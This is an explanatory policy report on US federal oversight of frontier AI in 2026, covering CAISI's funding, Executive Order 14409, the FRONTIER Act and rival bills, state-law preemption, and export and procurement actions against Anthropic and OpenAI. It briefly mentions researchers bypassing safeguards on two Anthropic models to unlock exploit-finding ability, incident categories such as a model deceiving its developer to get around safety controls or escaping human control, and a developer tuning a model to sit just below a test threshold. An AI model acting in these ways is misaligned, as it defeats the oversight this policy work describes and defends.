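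Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the people CAISI needs can easily earn more in private companies. But pay does not explain why there are more such people at the British institute, where salaries are similar. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, and some senior scientists can earn more under special rules.

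### The budget

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. It also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The appropriation and half the loan add up to about $15 million for the year. IFP notes that the government approved the loan for narrower purposes, before CAISI had its current name and tasks.

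Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes Congress's wording, which gives "up to" $10 million to CAISI and "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Reports that CAISI has a $55 million budget mistake NIST's wider AI funding for CAISI's own. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, also distinguished between the two amounts in a letter to Congress that more than 20 organisations signed.

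Several people and organisations have proposed larger budgets:

| Actual or proposed funding for CAISI | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Appropriation and half the loan | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| FAS's proposal for an enlarged centre | $67–155 million |
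| IFP's estimate for all assigned tasks | $84 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million |

H.R. 9363 would thus authorise less than the president requested. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact sum. Transformer's sources say a House rule capped the funding at $20 million. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

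IFP's $84 million would pay for everything the administration asks of CAISI in its 2025 AI Action Plan. About $25 million would go to developing tests and standards, and $14 million to running tests and following progress in AI. Another $14 million would bring experts into government and pay for work with companies and other countries. The remaining $32 million or so would cover computing, contractors and support staff. With $26 million, CAISI could test new models for the most serious risks but would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or industry.

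IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and CAISI would need less money if the government gave it fewer tasks. But the administration assigned these tasks itself, and its budget request is close to IFP's minimum. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the request would support 34 new AI posts. That might double CAISI's staff if most of the posts went there. The request would also cut NIST's total funding by 54%, although two-thirds of the cut comes from not repeating one-off projects that Congress had added.

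The increase was not yet law on November 12, six weeks into the new fiscal year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft. Because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, CAISI may now have less money than it did in the summer.

### A ratio of 1 to 19,000

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 19,000 times CAISI's $15 million. This ratio doesn't show whether $15 million is enough. Much of the investment pays for chips and data centres, and the cost of testing a model doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips that trained it. The total also includes many companies that don't make frontier models. IFP estimates that CAISI could do its whole job with $84 million, and private investment would still be about 3,400 times that amount.

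CAISI has about 18% of the funding that IFP thinks its assigned tasks require. Even if it were fully funded, it would have no power to compel a lab.

### The British institute and the EU AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year, or about $88 million. That is almost six times CAISI's $15 million, a ratio Transformer also gives. ABC News reports a ratio of about eight to one because it leaves out CAISI's loan. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* mentions £360 million of government backing, which is presumably not an annual figure because it is more than five times the institute's stated budget.

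The gap is much larger relative to the size of each government's budget. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it devoted the same share of its budget to it as Britain does.

The British institute has no regulatory power either, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their best models. But it seems to have more influence within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed vulnerabilities that the institute found in their models, but none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since the companies choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported problems privately.

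The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. This figure includes lawyers, policy specialists and people who support European AI companies, so the number who test models is smaller. Unlike CAISI and the British institute, the office is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules.

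Britain hosts far less of the AI industry than the United States, yet it funds a larger testing institute. By most measures the EU hosts even less, but its officials have legal powers that CAISI lacks. Both cases are evidence against the idea that hosting AI companies leads a government to build regulatory capacity.

### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. If that is right, CAISI lost a director with recent experience at the frontier partly because of a dispute with one lab. CAISI will also find it difficult to recruit people who understand frontier models if the administration objects to their former employers.

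Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, took over as CAISI director and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described the appointment as temporary from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

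In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models in the summer, so the testing probably didn't end when the section came down. But the removal made it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies had agreed to.

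In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, reportedly because of national security concerns. The case for secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help criminals. But Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials, arguing that publishing the findings helps other researchers and alerts businesses to security flaws in Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

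CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 despite the halt, so officials may have made an exception or applied the ban only to American models. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and ABC News said in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Assessments of American labs' models are arguably the most valuable to the public, because without them people have to rely largely on the labs' own accounts.

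The White House has also taken closer control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

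Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more attention and money, and the Mythos episode suggests that it needs at least the attention. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. No public evidence shows that they have, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out while the assessments stay secret.

### Capacity in other agencies

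CAISI's small size may matter less if other agencies can do the work. The best candidate is the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. It has far more cybersecurity expertise than CAISI and plays a leading part in the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Those tests do not cover biological weapons or a model's tendency to escape human control, and the NSA could not stop a lab from releasing a model on the basis of an alarming result alone.

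The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and some of the government's largest supercomputers. Its scientists can check whether a model gives dangerous help with nuclear weapons, a test that requires classified information CAISI's unclassified evaluations cannot use. The department could also lend CAISI secure computers. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI there from the Commerce Department, partly because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth. But the Energy Department has no general authority over private AI developers.

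Sector regulators have the legal powers that the technical agencies lack. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an AI medical device off the market, bank supervisors can examine how a bank uses a model, and the Federal Trade Commission can demand a company's documents and punish it for deceiving customers. These powers mostly apply to particular products or kinds of conduct. A lab doesn't need approval from any of these regulators to release a general-purpose model, even if hospitals and banks will later use it.

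The $15 million figure understates the federal resources available for overseeing frontier AI, and nobody outside the government can say by how much, because the NSA does not publish what it spends on testing models. The other agencies add expertise, computers and some access to information, but they don't supply the missing legal authority. If an NSA test showed that an unreleased model could shut down power stations, officials could warn the lab and ask it to wait. To force a delay, they would have to rely on export controls or emergency powers that Congress did not write for AI.

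## Executive orders and bills in place of a federal AI law

The United States has no general law on frontier AI, so federal policy has come mainly from executive orders, which can use only the powers and money that Congress or the Constitution already provides. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills by executive order because no statute allowed it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI avoided that problem by relying on a statute passed during the same war.

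### The 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but one section required companies to report to the Commerce Department. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to describe the training run, explain who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and report its safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a top speed above 10^20 operations a second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

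The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had meant the law for military supplies, not surveys of commercial software, but no court ruled on the point while the order was in force.

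The information was all that the government could demand. A lab that reported alarming test results could legally release the model the next day.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule to make the reports quarterly. The statute did not change, so a later president could restore the reporting duty without new legislation, provided Congress keeps renewing the statute. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) lists frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that all still use the revoked order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

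### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 invites labs to give officials access to their models but requires nothing of them, whereas Biden's order required labs to provide information but gave officials no access to the models.

The order gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to design a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, working through the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers cannot look up that score, so the order lets them ask officials whether a model still in development qualifies.

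The government could get access to a model up to 30 days before the lab releases it to "other trusted partners". If a lab planned to give a model to those partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, officials could have it from early September. The lab and the government would choose the partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its network before criminals had the same tool.

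The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order also states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing" system, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A lab can therefore stay out of the framework, or join, do badly on the benchmark and still release the model.

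Labs may still find it difficult to stay out of the framework. Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as voluntary with "mandatory implications", and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that taking part could become an industry norm. A lab that declined would have to justify its decision to its customers and to a government that can restrict its exports.

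The order left much of the detail to the framework, including how officials would protect trade secrets and who could be a trusted partner. The finished framework was still unpublished in September. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the passing score could tune a model to stay just below it. The reasons for keeping the rules on partners and trade secrets secret are less clear, and without those rules outsiders cannot judge whether the government treats every lab alike.

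### Bills that would require information

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act that went far beyond frontier models, with sections on research security and liquid cooling (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act*). In July, its sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as backers.

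The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three levels of duties. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it. The developer would also have to notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security of critical safety incidents, which include the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

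A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years and including affiliated companies. It would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for an independent audit every year and report catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would face continuous outside assessment.

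The revenue test leaves a gap. A lab that spent $5 billion of investors' money on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would not count as "large". If it used the model only for its own research, it would have to send the government incident reports and little else.

The compute threshold, like California's, would miss efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower them.

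On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says the new version would make developers report near misses as well as actual incidents. Near misses are more common than disasters, so officials could learn from them sooner. But labs would have to recognise and admit to near misses, and the bill would need a definition precise enough to enforce.

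### Who would test the models

The bills differ over whether government employees or private firms should examine frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the government to do it. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Energy Department and require every developer above a compute threshold to take part before putting a model on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would need many more people who understand frontier models.

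The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Under Secretary license private firms, called independent verification organisations. Each very large developer would have to hire one and let it inspect unredacted records at any time. If the firm concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

Private firms can pay higher salaries than the government and may grow faster. But a firm that depends on one of a handful of labs for its income has a reason not to upset that lab. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem when it relied on Boeing employees to check the 737 MAX, although a verification firm would be a separate company. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the firms are independent of the industry. Trahan's November version would also give evaluators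 "embedded access" to the largest labs, so they could see more of how a lab works than its paperwork shows.

The July bill's test for acceptable risk is permissive. A developer's precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. For example, a model worth $20 billion a year to its users, with a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, would pass on a literal reading because its expected harm is $10 billion a year. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for labs' safety plans and could make them stricter than this test, but the bill's standard would not require this.

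### Powers to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to defend the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington.

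Violating such an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A lab that ignored one for a year would owe up to $3.65 billion for a single violation, or between 5% and 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $65 billion. Breaching the ordinary reporting and audit duties carries a maximum penalty of $1 million a day, or about 0.6% of that revenue over a year. A very large lab could afford that, though repeated violations would add up and wilful defiance of an emergency order would be a crime.

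The bill would also limit the government by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, with no comparable right to a hearing. Even if the bill became law, officials could try to avoid its procedure by citing another reason, such as national security.

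Trahan's update would let the government order specific fixes or pause a model when a developer had failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Officials would apparently no longer have to show that disaster was imminent, so they could act earlier but with a greater risk of error.

A draft from Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar also includes a power to block releases, along with a duty of care. This is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It adapts to new dangers better than a fixed list of requirements, but a lab may not know exactly what the duty requires until a regulator or court decides a case. Thune and Cruz's backing shows that some senior Republicans also support stopping dangerous models.

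Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed giving the government the power to shut down AI models. This power is more useful the earlier the government can act. Officials can order a lab or cloud company to switch off a model it runs, but they have no practical way to recall an open-weight model once people around the world have downloaded it.

The SAFE AI Act is still only an outline, so Congress has no text to vote on. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that two other Democrats released plans on the same day. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat released a draft to help people sue AI developers for damages. Lawsuits would give developers a financial reason to be careful, but victims can usually claim compensation only after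 the harm has happened. A lab also could not pay damages that exceed its assets and insurance.

The June order and the two most detailed bills compare as follows:

| | Executive Order 14409 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a classified cyber score, if they choose to take part | Developers above a compute threshold | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
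| Who tests | Federal agencies | Energy Department | Licensed private firms, for the largest labs |
| What officials can order | Nothing | Testing before release | Temporary suspension or restrictions in an emergency |
| State law | Stays in force | No preemption clause | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |

### Why preemption divides supporters of federal rules

Supporters of federal rules for frontier AI disagree about whether those rules should replace state laws. In the first large fight, the House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without setting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision.

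Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. According to Trahan, the White House later tried to add a ban to a defence bill, and when that failed it ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws.

The 2026 proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. The June draft would preempt them for three years, but much of what it offered would write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A week later, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026)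 reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft and that the party was split between compromising with Republicans and seeking much more sweeping regulation.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower preemption clause. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. The June draft would probably have invalidated a state limit on the size of training runs, but the FRONTIER Act's clause does not seem to cover such a limit.

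The later bill goes further in another respect, because its summary gives no end date for the preemption. The summary also names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. Trahan has praised those laws and warned that the 2025 ban would have erased them. Her position is consistent if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state duties they replace, and the FRONTIER Act is fairly strong on audits and penalties.

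Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the bill's sponsors responded to the group's objections, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more reserved.

The best argument for preempting state AI laws is that a lab trains one model for the whole country. If California regulates how the lab tests that model, people in the other 49 states live with a rule made by legislators they did not elect.

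A federal law can fail if officials choose not to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against that by letting state attorneys general receive the labs' reports and sue over violations. But the attorneys general could enforce only the duties Congress had written. If a new danger appeared and Congress did nothing, states would no longer have the power to add their own audit or reporting rules.

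### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control of Congress in January 2027. How much AI contributed to the result is uncertain. Trahan points to exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor, and to more than 40 local measures on data centres in 10 states, where voters chose limits in all but one. But people may want to limit a data centre because of noise or electricity prices, without having any view on frontier safety. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

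Polling gives clearer evidence that the public wants some regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. This agreement does not settle which guardrails to adopt. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which goes far beyond anything in the FRONTIER Act.

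No general frontier AI law had passed by early December. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

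The new Democratic majority in Congress is preparing to do more. Within days of the election, Wilkins (2026) described its planned bills in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*. On December 4, the Associated Press was still reporting on the party's plans in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Their committees could also subpoena the administration for the unpublished testing framework, or the labs for safety records, without the president's agreement. That would give Congress information it now lacks, though not a standing system for collecting it.

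Passing a law will be harder because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump will be in office until January 2029, and his June order rejected compulsory licensing. A bill that focuses on reporting and audits, and preempts some state laws to attract Republicans, therefore has better prospects than one that requires federal approval for every release. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that the president would be reluctant to veto, as the White House tried to do with its ban on state laws.

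## Export controls and procurement as case-by-case pressure on AI labs

While Congress debated frontier AI bills in 2026, the Trump administration used laws on exports and military purchasing against individual labs. It tried to shut Anthropic out of government work in February, forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and two weeks later persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. In September, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The year's events support his claim that the government has power over the labs, but it is less clear that they amount to regulation.

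### How chip export controls reach abroad

Export controls on AI chips are the clearest case of an industrial position turning into lasting legal power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive technology, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size.

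The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology, software or equipment, so it can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. Advanced chip factories all depend on American tools, so TSMC cannot easily ignore the rule. When the United States applied it to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. This power comes from American makers of factory equipment and design software, and the United States would still have it if every frontier lab moved abroad.

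Officials also make many decisions about chips one company at a time. Nvidia designed the H20 to score about 2,400, well below the threshold, but in April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence anyway. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for licences. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for the faster H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It required independent testing in the United States and capped sales to China at half of what American customers buy.

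Congress has tried to settle some of these choices by law. In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Negotiators dropped the act from the final bill that December. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would help inspectors find smuggled ones.

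An agency with legal authority, staff and money may still not use them. BIS has far more money than CAISI. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau asked to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, about 20 times CAISI's budget. But as of July, it had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

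American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

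Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Amazon and Google are military contractors, so the announcement, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power, a much greater threat than the loss of a $200 million agreement.

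The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from the department's sensitive systems, including those that contractors supply. Hegseth relied on two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. Anthropic challenged his use of section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces in a federal trial court in California. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

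Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

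The government had little evidence for the designation. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it could not access a model once it was running on the department's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin set the designation aside and blocked the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

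The appeals court had been more cautious. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the department's choice of AI during a military conflict.

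On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas read this as requiring no bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the department could not use old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

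The rulings' legal interpretations are compatible because they concern two differently worded laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the narrower law. The rulings conflict on the government's motive. The Pentagon wanted the same clause in all its AI contracts, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually buys elsewhere, and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all looks more like punishment. The appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, not that broader attempt.

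In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations (Thayer, 2026). This is a good reason for the Pentagon to avoid Claude, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, since the company had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

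Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The industry group CCIA also criticised the ruling for leaving contractors less certain of their position (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

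### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department took action against Anthropic in June, shortly after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that let users use the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department uses such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.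 Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The law firm Mayer Brown describes the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026). Lutnick cited a provision in the 2018 export law on interim controls for emerging technology, and a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence. That regulation applies only to users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, so it is a poor basis for a worldwide restriction.

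It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Fable's users receive answers, not the model's weights. The best argument for the department is that distillation might let a foreign lab copy the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that export rules already deal with a similar problem. Giving a foreigner in the United States the executable version of a program does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

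A published rule might have given the department a firmer basis for acting. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of advanced models, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them as too burdensome.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which invests in and supplies Anthropic, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm the report to Congress in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. He attributed the technical assessment to CAISI, whose findings seem to have had little influence. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary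 licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter did not need their approval.

Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* called export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose. On June 30, Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

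A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so the courts may never decide whether he had the power to impose it.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to stage a model release without a letter from the government. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed lab that announced a staged release on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the block on Mythos, and the details match Transformer's account of GPT-5.6. The lab had shown the government what its new models could do. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and expected a wider release within weeks.

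The administration later approved GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay was probably short, since an independent testing firm was ranking the model against its competitors by July. The approval had no defined legal meaning. Officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework, and no public order required OpenAI to wait.

OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. When Kessler was later asked how the government could get the next lab to cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

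### Discretionary power and regulatory capacity

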